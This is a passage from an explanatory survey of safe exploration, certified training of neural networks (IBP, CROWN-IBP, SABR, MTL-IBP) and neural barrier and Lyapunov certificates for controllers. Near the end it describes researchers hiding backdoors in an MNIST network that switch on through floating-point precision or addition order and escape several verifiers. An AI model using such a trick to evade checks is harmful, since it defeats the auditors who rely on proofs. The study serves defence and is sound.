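The behaviour policy can be a hand-written controller with some randomness added, or a network that imitates records of safe behaviour. Lim and colleagues don't run the imitating network on the live system because it can produce actions that are not in the records. They tested the method on two small benchmarks. In FrozenLake, a grid of 16 squares, the method learned faster and more consistently than standard Q-learning and ended up performing better than the behaviour policy. In CartPole, where a pole is balanced on a cart, it reached the best possible score when the behaviour policy was good, and the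 pole leaned less than under other methods with similar scores. The method performed poorly when actions were continuous and the behaviour policy came from records, which they attribute to imperfect imitation.

### Where the first safe policy comes from

All these methods assume that safe behaviour already exists. Every method needs some prior knowledge, because a learner that knows nothing about a system cannot rule out that its first action will be disastrous. As and colleagues call safety without prior knowledge unrealistic, and Vignola and colleagues call the problem ill-posed.

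Training is still useful under this assumption, because the starting policy only has to be safe, not good at its task. Checking one slow, cautious policy is much easier than checking the thousands a learner passes through. How convincing the check is depends on where the policy came from.

**Simulators.** A simulator can be inexact as long as someone knows how wrong it might be. Wendl and colleagues make a fallback more cautious by penalising it wherever different versions of the simulator disagree. In their simulated tasks, they chose how training and test differed. In the pole task, for instance, they varied the pole's length during training by up to 0.1 in either direction. The test on a real car is stronger evidence because nobody chose how the car differed from the simulator, but it covers only one car on one course.

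Wendl and colleagues also trained a fallback from about ten minutes of recorded driving on the real car, and SOOPER again improved on it within the cost limit. But a policy from the simulator drove the car, so collecting the data was only as safe as that policy. ActSafe's warm-up has a similar problem. The paper describes it as a controlled or supervised period, and on a real robot the supervision would have to prevent accidents. Hospitals are better placed because they already have records of treatment by clinicians.

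**Demonstrations and hand-written controllers.** A person can demonstrate safe behaviour, or an engineer can write a simple controller. In the navigation task with the smaller goal, a hand-written policy that only braked kept the robot within the limit, though it learned more slowly than with a trained fallback. Braking is an easy fallback for a ground robot, but an aircraft cannot stop in mid-air.

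The other assumptions can be harder to check than the starting policy. Suppose the patient's comfort can fall by 4 points per milliamp instead of 2. SafeOpt would still calculate a pessimistic value of 5.5 at 3 mA and allow that current, even though the true score might be 4. No number of trials at 2 mA would reveal the mistake. If the doctor cautiously sets L to 4, the pessimistic value at 3 mA is only 3.5, and SafeOpt never leaves 2 mA.

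Calibration is also uncertain when the model is a group of neural networks. The networks learn from the same data, so they can all make the same mistake. When they do, they agree with each other and the measured uncertainty is low. Wendl and colleagues found the estimates reliable in their experiments, but they have no proof that this holds for neural networks in general.

Some of the theorem's assumptions can fail without causing harm. Wendl and colleagues added random disturbances of up to 0.25 to commands that ranged from −1 to 1. This noise violated the theorem's assumptions, and the fallbacks had not been trained with it, but SOOPER still met the limit in every task. They conclude that a sufficiently cautious fallback can make up for noise that the theorem doesn't cover.

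### What the learner never reaches

Even when every assumption holds, a learner can miss the best option because it cannot get there safely. Suppose the true score at 3 mA is 6.5 and SafeOpt has measured it almost exactly. The highest pessimistic value it can give 4 mA is then 4.5, so it will never try that setting. Even if 6 mA would score 9, SafeOpt will never reach it. Sui and colleagues point out that this limit applies to any algorithm with the same knowledge, which is why their theorem guarantees only the best reachable setting.

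Smaller steps sometimes solve the problem. If the device also has a 3.5 mA setting, the pessimistic value there is about 5.5, so SafeOpt can try it, and a good score could then allow it to try 4 mA. But this only works if every setting in between is safe. If comfort really drops below 5 at around 4 mA, no series of safe trials can cross the unsafe range. The doctor would need a second seed beyond that range, with separate evidence that it is safe.

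ActSafe's guarantee has the same limit. SOOPER's second theorem guarantees progress towards the best safe policy overall, but it needs a stronger assumption, that from every state the fallback incurs no more cost than the best safe policy would.

A delivery robot's best route might cross a narrow bridge, while its fallback can drive only on open ground. At the start of the bridge, the forecast includes a fall, so the fallback takes over and the robot turns back. A better model of the bridge would not change this, because the forecast is correct that this fallback would fall off. The robot can use the bridge only if its designer provides a fallback that can cross it.

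## Training a network so that its outputs can be proved safe

Careful exploration limits the harm a system does while it learns, but it does not show what the finished network will output for inputs that nobody has tried. After training, a verifier can sometimes determine whether those outputs are safe, as it did for the small ACAS Xu networks. On larger networks it often runs out of time, because the work can grow exponentially with the size of the network. Certified training makes a proof easier to find by training the network to minimize a computed upper bound on its worst-case error.

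Most of this research uses image classifiers and studies one input-output property, robustness, which requires the network to give the correct class for an image and for every slightly altered version of it. Researchers usually allow each pixel value to change independently by up to ε, on a scale from 0 to 1. Images store each value as one of 256 levels, so ε = 2/255 allows a change of up to two levels up or down. A colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, so this ε allows more than 10^2,000 altered versions, far too many to test one by one.

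### Attacks find errors but prove nothing

The loss is the number that measures how wrong an output is, and the worst-case loss is the highest loss that any allowed change can cause. For a large network, computing it exactly takes too long, so training has to use an estimate from below or from above:

loss on the worst input found ≤ worst-case loss ≤ computed upper bound

Adversarial training uses the estimate on the left. For each training image, an attack called projected gradient descent starts from a randomly altered version. It repeatedly shifts the pixels in the direction that raises the loss, and if a pixel passes the limit on how far it may change, the attack moves it back to that limit. The training program then adjusts the network to classify the resulting image correctly.

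Networks trained this way are much harder to fool, but a failed attack does not prove that no harmful change exists. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) gives an example with a handwritten eight. An attack with 200 steps and 10 random restarts found no altered version that the network misread, but an exhaustive search found one that it classified as a two.

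Certified training uses the upper bound on the right. If that bound is low enough, no allowed change can make the network wrong. Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2024) compared adversarial and certified training in *CTBENCH*, using MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, with ε = 0.3. An adversarially trained network withstood attacks on 93.8 per cent of the test images, but a verifier that spent up to 1,000 seconds on each of the first ten images could not prove robustness for any of them. A network with basic certified training withstood attacks on 94.3 per cent of the images, and the verifier proved robustness for 93.8 per cent.

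By contrast, a small study, *Veriphi* (Deshmukh, Savin and Arya, 2026), verified an adversarially trained network on 58 per cent of sampled colour photographs at ε = 0.008, and a network with certified training on none. However, the adversarial training used changes four times as large as the certified training did. The certified network also did no better than one with ordinary training, which suggests that its training had failed. Still, the result shows that a verifier can sometimes verify small adversarially trained networks when the changes are tiny.

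### Interval bound propagation

The simplest way to compute an upper bound is interval bound propagation (IBP). It gives every unit in the network a range that contains all the values the unit can take, and works out these ranges layer by layer. If a layer computes Wx + b, and its inputs have ranges with centres μ and half-widths r, then

new centre = Wμ + b

new half-width = |W| r

Here |W| is the matrix W with the minus signs removed from its entries. Most networks then apply a function called ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. IBP applies ReLU to both ends of each range.

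A network with two inputs and two hidden units shows how this works:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

margin = 2h₁ − h₂

The margin is the score of the correct class minus the score of the other class, so the network is right whenever the margin is positive. At the input (1, 0), both hidden units equal 1 and the margin is 1.

| Quantity | Inputs vary by 0.1 | Inputs vary by 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
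| x₁ | 0.9 to 1.1 | 0.8 to 1.2 |
| x₂ | −0.1 to 0.1 | −0.2 to 0.2 |
| h₁ | 0.8 to 1.2 | 0.6 to 1.4 |
| h₂ | 0.8 to 1.2 | 0.6 to 1.4 |
| Computed minimum margin | 2 × 0.8 − 1.2 = 0.4 | 2 × 0.6 − 1.4 = −0.2 |
| True minimum margin | 0.6 | 0.2 |

When the inputs vary by 0.1, the computed minimum is positive, so IBP certifies the input. At 0.2, the minimum is negative and IBP certifies nothing, although the network is safe. The computed minimum is too low because IBP combines the lowest h₁, which requires x₁ = 0.8, with the highest h₂, which requires x₁ = 1.2, and no single input has both values. When the inputs vary by ε, the computed minimum is 1 − 6ε and the true minimum is 1 − 4ε, so IBP can certify variations up to about 0.17, while the network is safe up to 0.25. This kind of error can make IBP fail to certify a safe network, but it never makes IBP certify an unsafe one.

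Gowal and colleagues tighten the bound slightly by computing the margin directly from the last hidden layer. Suppose the network gave the two classes separate scores of 3h₁ and h₁ + h₂. When the inputs vary by 0.1, the lowest possible first score and the highest possible second score are both 2.4, so bounding the scores separately gives a minimum margin of 0. Subtracting the formulas first gives 2h₁ − h₂ again, which has the better bound of 0.4.

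To train with these bounds, the program converts the margin m into a loss. With two classes, the usual choice is ℓ(m) = ln(1 + e^(−m)), which is small when the margin is large. The full training loss is

κ × ℓ(margin on the original input) + (1 − κ) × ℓ(computed minimum margin)

where κ, between 0 and 1, sets the weight on ordinary accuracy.

Training can then change the network until the bound is high enough to certify the input. In the example with a variation of 0.2, halving the weight of x₂ in both hidden units raises the computed minimum from −0.2 to 0.1, so IBP certifies the input. The margin at (1, 0) itself stays at 1. But the network now responds less to x₂, which lowers ordinary accuracy if x₂ helps distinguish the classes for other inputs.

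In practice, networks adapt to IBP surprisingly well. In Gowal and colleagues' network, IBP left 8.21 per cent of MNIST test images without a proof at ε = 0.3, and a far slower exact method reduced this only to 8.05 per cent. Training with IBP is also fast. On a small network, one pass through the training data took 3.5 seconds, compared with 1.5 seconds for ordinary training, 8.5 seconds for adversarial training and two minutes for an earlier certified method.

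A network trained to fit one verifier's bounds may get poor results from another verifier. In *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019) trained an MNIST network with interval bound propagation (IBP) and checked it at ε = 0.3 with CROWN, a method that usually gives much tighter bounds. CROWN left 65.3 per cent of the images unproved, compared with 10.7 per cent for IBP. An auditor who gets a poor result from one verifier should therefore try the bound used in training, or a complete verifier, which finds either a proof or a counterexample given enough time.

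### Widening the input region gradually

Ranges can grow very quickly from layer to layer. Müller, Eckert and colleagues (2022) found in *Certified Training* that most weight layers in their networks widened the ranges by a factor of 10 to 100. Early in training, the bounds are too loose to give the program much useful guidance. Zhang and colleagues report that training on IBP alone often fails to converge.

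Developers therefore start with ordinary training, where ε = 0, and slowly raise ε to the target. The network first learns the task and then adapts to each slightly larger region. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) describes the schedule now in common use. After a few passes of ordinary training, ε grows exponentially for the first quarter of the widening phase and linearly after that.

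Gowal and colleagues also lower κ from 1 to 0.5 during training, which gradually shifts weight from ordinary accuracy to the bound. Later work dropped this step as unnecessary, but Kaulen and colleagues found it crucial for the best results from IBP. The final ε can also be larger than the one the developer wants to certify. Gowal and colleagues trained with 0.2 to certify 0.1 because this made the network more robust on new images.

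### CROWN-IBP, SABR and MTL-IBP

A loose bound penalises a network for errors it cannot make, such as the margin of −0.2 in the example, and so reduces accuracy more than necessary. Training on tighter bounds should reduce this problem, but it has usually given worse results. Müller and colleagues attribute this to harder optimisation problems. Newer methods therefore keep IBP and soften its effect.

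The table compares the losses for the example network, with inputs that vary by 0.2 and κ = 0. Here m_IBP is the minimum margin that IBP computes, m_CROWN is a tighter estimate and m_adv is the margin at the worst input an attack finds. The true worst-case loss is 0.60.

| Method | Loss | Setting | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | ℓ(m_adv) | none | 0.60 |
| IBP | ℓ(m_IBP) | none | 0.80 |
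| CROWN-IBP | ℓ((1 − β) m_IBP + β m_CROWN) | β = 0.5 | 0.69 |
| SABR | ℓ(m_IBP, computed for a smaller box) | λ = 0.5 | 0.69 |
| MTL-IBP | (1 − α) ℓ(m_adv) + α ℓ(m_IBP) | α = 0.5 | 0.70 |

**CROWN-IBP**, the method of Zhang and colleagues, mixes the IBP margin with one from CROWN. CROWN works backwards from the output and replaces each ReLU with straight lines above and below it, so it accounts for which units depend on the same inputs. In the example, both ReLUs receive only positive numbers and leave them unchanged. CROWN therefore reduces the margin to x₁ − 3x₂ and finds the true minimum of 0.2. Averaging this with the IBP margin of −0.2 gives a margin of 0.

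Full CROWN repeats the backward calculation for every layer, which is too slow for training. CROWN-IBP uses IBP for the hidden layers and works backwards only once, from the output. Its tighter bound keeps early training stable, but IBP gives better results for large regions, so the weight β on the tighter bound usually falls from 1 to 0 as ε grows. Zhang and colleagues kept β at 1 for ε = 2/255 on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes. The share of images without a proof was 46.0 per cent, compared with an earlier 55.9 per cent for IBP.

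**SABR**, from Müller and colleagues, runs an attack and then applies IBP only to a small box containing the input the attack finds. The box has half-width λε and must fit inside the allowed region. In the example, the worst input is (0.8, 0.2). With λ = 0.5, the box has a half-width of 0.1, so its centre must move to (0.9, 0.1) to keep it inside the region. IBP then computes a minimum margin of 0. Using a smaller box makes the ranges grow more slowly.

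**MTL-IBP**, an even simpler method, takes a weighted average of the adversarial loss and the IBP loss (De Palma, Bunel and colleagues, 2023, *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations*). In the example, these losses are 0.60 and 0.80, so a weight of α = 0.5 gives 0.70.

Setting λ or α to zero gives adversarial training, and setting it to one gives IBP. In between, neither method guarantees an upper bound on the worst-case loss. SABR's attack can miss the worst input, which may then lie outside the small box, and MTL-IBP's average can fall below the true value. The training loss therefore can't prove the network safe, and a verifier has to check the whole region afterwards. De Palma and colleagues found that the setting that best approximates the true worst-case loss is not always the best choice. A good setting makes the network easy enough to verify and reduces accuracy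 as little as possible.

### How much the newer methods gain

Researchers report two figures for each network. Ordinary accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that the network classifies correctly. Certified accuracy is the share that it classifies correctly and for which a verifier proves that no allowed change to the image would change the network's answer. For years, researchers compared new methods with published figures for old ones, even when the tuning and the verifiers differed.

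Mao and colleagues reran the main methods with the same code, careful tuning and the same verifier. They also fixed errors in how earlier programs rescaled values inside the network. For large values of ε, much of the newer methods' reported advantage over IBP then disappeared. On MNIST with ε = 0.3, the best newer methods left 6.38 per cent of images uncertified in published results, against 6.90 per cent for IBP. In the new comparison, the figures were 6.05 and 6.20 per cent.

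Kaulen and colleagues object that even this benchmark compares only one network per method. Each method can trade ordinary accuracy for certified accuracy, so a single network may look better only because its developers chose a different balance. They therefore compared the methods across the whole trade-off:

1. An optimiser tried 100 combinations of settings in each of three runs, covering the learning rate, the widening schedule, the training ε and each method's own weights.
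2. It scored every network on ordinary accuracy and on a quick estimate of certified accuracy.
3. It kept the networks that no other network matched or beat on both scores. Together these form a curve, called a Pareto front.
4. A complete verifier then checked a selection of these networks, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image.

The next table shows the CIFAR-10 results of Kaulen and colleagues beside those of Mao and colleagues. Each cell gives ordinary accuracy, then certified accuracy. For each method, Kaulen and colleagues picked the network from their curve that compared best with the earlier benchmark.

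| ε | Method | Mao and colleagues | Kaulen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | IBP | 67.5% / 56.0% | 69.2% / 56.0% |
| 2/255 | CROWN-IBP | 67.6% / 57.1% | 76.3% / 60.9% |
| 2/255 | SABR | 77.9% / 63.6% | 80.2% / 64.4% |
| 2/255 | MTL-IBP | 78.8% / 64.4% | 79.9% / 64.5% |
| 8/255 | IBP | 48.5% / 35.3% | 51.0% / 35.4% |
| 8/255 | CROWN-IBP | 48.3% / 32.6% | 52.5% / 34.4% |
| 8/255 | SABR | 52.7% / 35.3% | 56.1% / 34.3% |
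| 8/255 | MTL-IBP | 54.3% / 35.4% | 54.2% / 35.3% |

Older methods performed better in the new comparison than in their published results. At ε = 2/255, MTL-IBP's lead over CROWN-IBP in certified accuracy was 9.3 points in the original results but 3.6 points in the new comparison. Kaulen and colleagues conclude that progress has stalled at ε = 8/255, because all four methods achieve broadly similar results there.

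For small changes, SABR gives the highest ordinary accuracy. One SABR network reached 82.0 per cent ordinary accuracy and 64.1 per cent certified accuracy. MTL-IBP gives the highest certified accuracy, but only by a small margin. For large changes (8/255), Kaulen and colleagues recommend IBP or CROWN-IBP for high ordinary accuracy, and SABR or MTL-IBP for high certified accuracy. In the table, however, IBP has the highest certified accuracy and SABR the highest ordinary accuracy. Because these differences are small, plain IBP is a sensible first choice for large changes, as it is the simplest method.

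All these figures are somewhat optimistic because Kaulen and colleagues tuned on the test images, a custom in the field that they call "clearly problematic". When they tuned on separate images, every curve at 2/255 was worse.

Training for certification greatly lowers accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images. The same type of network reaches 91.3 per cent with ordinary training, about ten points more than when it is trained for certification at 2/255. At 8/255, the certified networks misclassify almost half of the unaltered photographs. For a pedestrian detector, those ordinary mistakes could easily do more harm than the altered images that the certificate covers. The loss can be negligible on simpler tasks. On MNIST with ε = 0.1, an MTL-IBP network reached 99.2 per cent, compared with 99.5 per cent for ordinary training.

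Running several certified networks side by side may not help much. On MNIST with ε = 0.3, Mao and colleagues found that 452 of the 10,000 test images could not be certified with any of six training methods. If the methods failed independently, almost no image would be uncertified with all six.

A developer can save a good deal of computing time in the final check by lowering the time limit per image. When Kaulen and colleagues cut the limit from 1,000 to 100 seconds on CIFAR-10, their curves stayed the same, and the total verification time for MTL-IBP at 2/255 fell from 1,311 to 208 hours.

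### Do small changes represent real hazards?

In real use, fog, glare or a tilted lens changes many pixels at once, by much larger amounts and in related ways. A certificate for ε = 2/255 does not cover these changes, because it applies only when each pixel changes by at most two brightness levels.

Certified training sometimes helps with natural shifts in the input that it doesn't target, but not reliably. Mao and colleagues tested their MNIST networks on 15 kinds of corruption that were absent from training. Compared with ordinary training, certified training greatly improved accuracy on some corruptions and markedly reduced it on others, such as changed brightness. To certify a network against natural shifts, developers need input regions that describe those shifts.

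The method allows other regions and requirements, because Gowal and colleagues' formulation covers any linear condition on the outputs over a chosen set of inputs. For an insulin controller, the condition could be that the dose stays below a maximum for every glucose reading within the sensor's stated error, a hazard that engineers have measured.

In *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding*, Le, Duong and colleagues (2026) did this for a network that reconstructs images from a radio signal. Their region covers noise on the radio channel and the receiver's error in estimating the signal's phase. A phase error rotates every part of the signal by the same angle, so they described it with two numbers instead of a separate range for each part. For the largest network, this lowered the typical certified error from 0.46 to 0.27.

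They also trained the network to be less sensitive by penalizing the most that its output can change per unit of change in the input. For phase errors of up to 10 degrees, they certified 192 cases as safe using both measures, compared with 19 using the training alone. In a test with two real radios, the worst error was 0.082, below the certified limit of 0.128.

The test supports the choice of region but does not prove it right, since it covered only one pair of radios and one image from each of ten classes. The certificate applies only if the receiver corrects the signal's strength exactly and the noise and phase error stay within the chosen range.

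A certified accuracy of 64 per cent is measured on test images with known labels. For a new image, a verifier can prove that small changes will not alter the network's answer, but not that the answer is correct. Proofs about single outputs also do not make the whole control loop safe, as the ACAS Xu networks showed.

### From the idealised network to the deployed one

Verifiers usually analyze a network as if it computed with exact real numbers, but the deployed network runs on a computer that rounds. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, show that a proof that is correct under exact arithmetic may not hold for the deployed network.

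The problem comes from the order of the calculation as well as from rounding. In standard 64-bit floating-point arithmetic, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ gives 0, because 2⁵³ + 1 has too many digits to store exactly and is rounded to 2⁵³. Subtracting first, as in 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1, gives 1. The order in which a computer adds numbers can depend on the processor, the software library and the number of inputs it processes at once.

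Szász and colleagues hid backdoors in an MNIST network by adding units that compute sums whose results depend on the precision and order of addition. The units switch the network to wrong answers when the result matches a particular precision or order. One network classified 98.11 per cent of test images correctly when a graphics processor handled ten at a time, but only 0.11 per cent when the same processor handled them one at a time.

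They then tested eight verifiers, some in several configurations. All of them detected the easiest of the backdoors that depend on the order of addition, but none detected the hardest of these or the one that depends on precision. The hardest order-of-addition backdoor did not activate in any of the eight environments they tried, but a proof that ignores it is still wrong.

These networks were built to deceive, and rounding is a much smaller problem for an honest developer. In the two-unit example, 32-bit rounding would change the margin by less than a millionth, which is far too little to cancel a certified minimum of 0.4. A developer can allow for rounding by requiring the certified margin to exceed the largest possible rounding error, rather than just zero. But someone has to determine that error for the actual network, and an auditor who receives a network from an outside supplier cannot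 assume that it is small.

The guarantee can also be made exact. Szász and colleagues prove that IBP gives correct bounds for the deployed network if both use the same precision, rounding and order of operations, and these never vary. This is easier to arrange on a small dedicated controller than on a server that splits the work among many processors. If the order can vary, the verifier has to cover every possible order, and Szász and colleagues suspect that finding the worst one is computationally intractable. Fixed-point arithmetic, which stores every number with a set number of digits after the point, is an alternative because its rounding error has a known limit.

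A certificate used in an audit should name the exact network file, the numerical precision, the hardware, the software version and the number of inputs processed at once. If any of these changes, the proof may no longer apply, even if the network's parameters stay the same.

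## Training a controller together with a proof of safety

The ACAS Xu networks showed that even sensible outputs can lead to a collision, because each decision changes the state the controller acts on next. To prove that the whole system stays safe, a developer needs a certificate, a function of the system's state whose properties rule out failure. The developer can train this function as a neural network alongside the controller.

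### Why good outputs are not enough

Suppose a small robot drives along a domed path that slopes away from its centre line and ends in a drop 3 metres to either side. Its position x is its distance to the right of the centre, in metres. At each step the slope increases x by a fifth, and a network adds a sideways correction u:

next x = 1.2x + u, where u = −0.7x, limited to between −0.3 and 0.3

A verifier could easily prove that this network always steers towards the centre, and that it steers as hard as it can whenever the robot is more than 43 centimetres away. But a robot that starts at 2 metres moves to 2.1, then to 2.22, and goes over the edge at the seventh step, even though the network chose the best available output each time.

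One remedy is to bound all the positions the robot could reach after one step, then use that range as the start of the next step. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on a leading verifier, describes this approach. It covers only a limited number of steps, and the errors can build up. If the robot starts within 1 metre of the centre, bounding 1.2x and u separately gives distances of up to 1.5, 2.1, 2.82 and 3.68 metres from the centre over the next four steps, even though every robot that starts there actually moves towards the centre.

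### Barrier certificates and Lyapunov functions

A barrier certificate B separates the starting states from the failure states. It has to meet three conditions:

- B ≤ 0 in every starting state.
- B > 0 in every failure state.
- If B ≤ 0 in one state, then B ≤ 0 in the next state too.

Together, these conditions mean that the system never fails, however long it runs, even though the proof covers only one step at a time. The control barrier functions in run-time filters use the same idea with the opposite sign. They correct actions during use, whereas a barrier certificate proves in advance that the controller's own actions are safe.

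If the robot starts within 1 metre of the centre, B(x) = |x| − 1.4 is a valid certificate. B is at most −0.4 in the starting states and at least 1.6 beyond the edges, so it meets the first two conditions. For the third, only the right-hand side needs checking, because the left mirrors it. From the centre to 0.43 metres, the next position is 0.5x, which is at most 0.21. From there to 1.4 metres, it is 1.2x − 0.3, which is at most 1.38. Both bounds are below 1.4, so the robot never gets past 1.4 metres.

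A Lyapunov function V, like the one in Berkenkamp and colleagues' exploration method, proves something stronger, that the system moves towards a target. It is zero there and positive elsewhere, and has to fall by at least a fixed fraction κ at every step:

V(next x) ≤ (1 − κ) V(x)

For the robot, V(x) = |x| meets this condition with κ = 0.014 up to 1.4 metres from the centre. From 1.4 metres, the robot moves to 1.38 metres, so V falls by just over 1.4 per cent, and it falls by a larger percentage closer to the centre. The robot therefore returns to the centre from anywhere in this range, so the range is part of its region of attraction.

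At exactly 1.5 metres, the correction cancels the slope and the robot stays still. The function |x| − 1.5 is still a valid barrier certificate, but no Lyapunov function could be valid at that position. A Lyapunov function suits a drone that has to hover in one place, while a barrier certificate also suits a car that never settles anywhere.

### Checking every state

The verifier in the tutorial, α,β-CROWN, treats the controller, the model of the system and the certificate as one large function, and tries to prove an inequality for every state in a box. For the robot, the box could be the whole path, from −3 to 3 metres. The tutorial's version requires that in each state, either V(x) is at least 1.4, or V falls by the required fraction and the next state is still in the box. Requiring V to fall throughout the box would reject a good certificate, because V rises at 2 metres.

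The verifier then works in three stages:

1. It searches for a state that breaks the condition, by following the gradient from many starting points.
2. If it finds none, it computes bounds for the whole box at once.
3. If the bounds are too loose, it splits the box, discards the parts it can prove and splits the rest again.

The result is "verified", "falsified" or, if time runs out, "unknown".

Splitting the robot's range of positions once, at 0.7 metres, is enough to prove the third barrier condition. For positions from 0 to 1.4 metres, separate bounds on 1.2x and u allow a next position of up to 1.68, which is too loose to prove the condition. Below 0.7 metres, the same calculation gives at most 0.84. Above 0.7, the correction is always −0.3, so the next position is at most 1.38.

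A graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of such boxes at once. *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) used α,β-CROWN to verify a controller for an oscillator with two state variables in 4 seconds, while dReal, an older general-purpose solver, took almost 11 hours.

### The training loop

For most robots nobody can write down a certificate by hand. The usual way to train one is counterexample-guided inductive synthesis:

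1. Train a controller and a certificate on sampled states. The loss is zero where the conditions hold and grows with the size of any violation.
2. Search for a state that breaks a condition.
3. If the search finds one, add it to the training data and train again.
4. If it finds none, run the verifier. Stop if the verifier proves the conditions, and return to step 3 if it finds a counterexample.

The last step is necessary because training on samples does not prove that the conditions hold across the whole state space, as *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (2026) explains.

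Suppose the first candidate for the robot is |x| − 2. The verifier returns the position 1.95, from which the robot moves to 2.04. The correction is already at its limit, so training shrinks the region to 1.7 metres. The verifier then returns 1.69, from which the robot moves to 1.73. Training shrinks the region again, to 1.4 metres, and the verifier proves that no counterexample is left.

If the region shrinks until it contains almost no states, the Lyapunov function still meets every condition but is useless. *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2024) therefore adds a penalty whenever too few sampled states lie inside the region.

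### When the loop does not end

Nothing guarantees that the loop finishes, and there are several possible reasons if it doesn't:

- The task may be impossible. If the robot can start at 2 metres, no correction within the limit will save it.
- The certificate network may be too small to represent a valid certificate.
- Each repair may create new violations elsewhere.
- The verifier may run out of time on a certificate that is in fact valid.

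The third problem is common when the first controller is poor. In the two-stage study, Li and colleagues tried training controllers on counterexamples from the start for a cart that balances a pole and a drone that moves in a vertical plane. This approach never produced a verifiable result, because counterexamples accumulated faster than training could remove them. When they first trained a controller that nearly worked and then used counterexamples, they obtained a full proof for the cart in all five runs.

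If the loop has not finished, the developer has no proof of safety, however few counterexamples remain, though the controller may still be safe. Simulating the system from the latest counterexample helps locate the problem. If the system fails from there, the controller needs work or the region is too large. If it stays safe, the certificate alone may be at fault.

### Training on regions instead of points

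Even a valid certificate can be very slow to verify. Training on counterexamples removes violations at individual states but does not tighten the bounds that the verifier computes. Shi and colleagues apply certified training to this problem. Their training examples are boxes that together cover every state of interest, and the loss is a computed upper bound on the violation in each box. Whenever the program cannot prove that a box contains no violation, it splits the box in two along the dimension that lowers the loss most.

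For the planar drone, the number of boxes grew from about 46,000 to 29 million. By the end of training, a single pass of bounds could prove 95.6 per cent of them. The verifier then started from these boxes and proved the rest.

The table compares the results with those of earlier counterexample-guided training. The certified share is the volume of the proven region of attraction divided by the volume of the box that Shi and colleagues examined.

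| System | State quantities | Training time | Final check: earlier → new | Certified share: earlier → new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum with a strong motor | 2 | 1.7 minutes | 33 → 1.8 seconds | 41.5% → 87.7% |
| Cart and pole | 4 | 49 minutes | 2.2 minutes → 2.7 seconds | 0.2% → 8.4% |
| Planar drone | 6 | 1.5 hours | 1.1 hours → 49 seconds | 0.06% → 1.0% |
| Planar drone with lidar | 8 | 2 hours | 8.9 → 0.8 hours | 0.0007% → 0.1% |

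The last drone receives only distance readings, so four of its eight quantities describe its motion and the other four describe the errors in its estimates of that motion. Without the boxes from training, the final check for this drone was still running after 12 hours.

The small shares look worse than they are, because a region that spans 43 per cent of the box in each of eight dimensions fills only about 0.1 per cent of its volume. Still, most of the examined states have no guarantee. The method also moves much of the work into training. For the six-quantity drone, training and checking together took 1.5 hours, compared with 1.2 hours for the earlier method.

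Clement, Pierro and colleagues (2026), in *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates*, also use counterexamples but search for them differently. They fix the controller and train only the certificate, which approximates the value function of a reachability-based filter. The certificate must be positive in every failure state, and the system must never leave the region where the certificate is zero or less.

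A gradient-based search looks only near its starting points, so it can miss violations elsewhere and start the slow final check too soon. Clement and colleagues instead sample states from the whole space, label each as a violation or not, and train a set of decision trees on the labels. The trees divide the space into boxes, and the program looks for new counterexamples in the boxes that appear to contain violations. It tests each one before using it, so an inaccurate box wastes time but does not corrupt the training data. A separate exact verifier provides the proof.

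| System | State quantities | Safe states certified: gradient search → boxes | Total time: gradient search → boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 96.9% → 97.4% | 3.7 → 1.8 minutes |
| Vehicle avoiding an obstacle | 3 | 94.3% → 94.6% | 97 → 21 minutes |
| Model racing car | 4 | none → 61.6% | over 150 → 29 minutes |
| Cart and pole | 4 | 45.9% → 45.0% | 139 → 33 minutes |
| Robot arm | 6 | 49.0% → 69.9% | 133 → 29 minutes |

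Here a state counts as safe if the controller, starting from it, stayed within its limits for 100 simulated steps, so these percentages cannot be compared with the shares in the previous table. The figures are averages over three random seeds, and the gradient search times varied widely between runs. The gain in speed is clearer than the gain in coverage, which is substantial only for the car and the arm. On the cart, the regions where violations occur have curved boundaries that rectangular boxes fit poorly.

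### The limit set by dimension

As with the grids for reachability-based filters, the splitting work can grow exponentially with the number of state quantities. In the two-stage study, the proof for the cart, which has four quantities, took 21 hours. For the planar drone, which has six, Li and colleagues could prove only that it never leaves one small region, and that took 58 hours. For a drone that moves in three dimensions and has twelve quantities, longer searches often still found counterexamples. The evidence for that controller is more than a million simulated flights, all of which reached the target.

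Shi and colleagues got further partly because their model moves in fixed time steps of 0.01 or 0.05 seconds. Li and colleagues' model is continuous, so the verifier has to bound products of the certificate's slope and the system's motion, which is harder. However, Shi and colleagues' proof doesn't cover the moments between time steps.

Most of the splitting is unnecessary when a system is monotone, meaning that raising any quantity in its state or input never lowers any quantity in its next state. On a motorway, for example, more cars in one section never lead to fewer cars in another. *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour, 2026) proves that if such a system is safe, it has a barrier certificate that is also monotone. The proof assumes that failure means too much of something, so increasing any quantity in an unsafe state never makes it safe.

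The highest corner of each box is then its worst state. The robot on the domed path is monotone. If one step takes it from 1.4 metres to 1.38, a step from any position between 0.7 and 1.4 cannot take it further right than 1.38. Simulating one step from 1.4 therefore gives a limit on how far right the robot can end up from anywhere in the box. Alavi and colleagues train a monotone network on the corners, and a loss of exactly zero proves the certificate without a separate verifier. If the loss stays above zero, the program refines the boxes or looks several steps ahead, and reports failure when its budget runs out.

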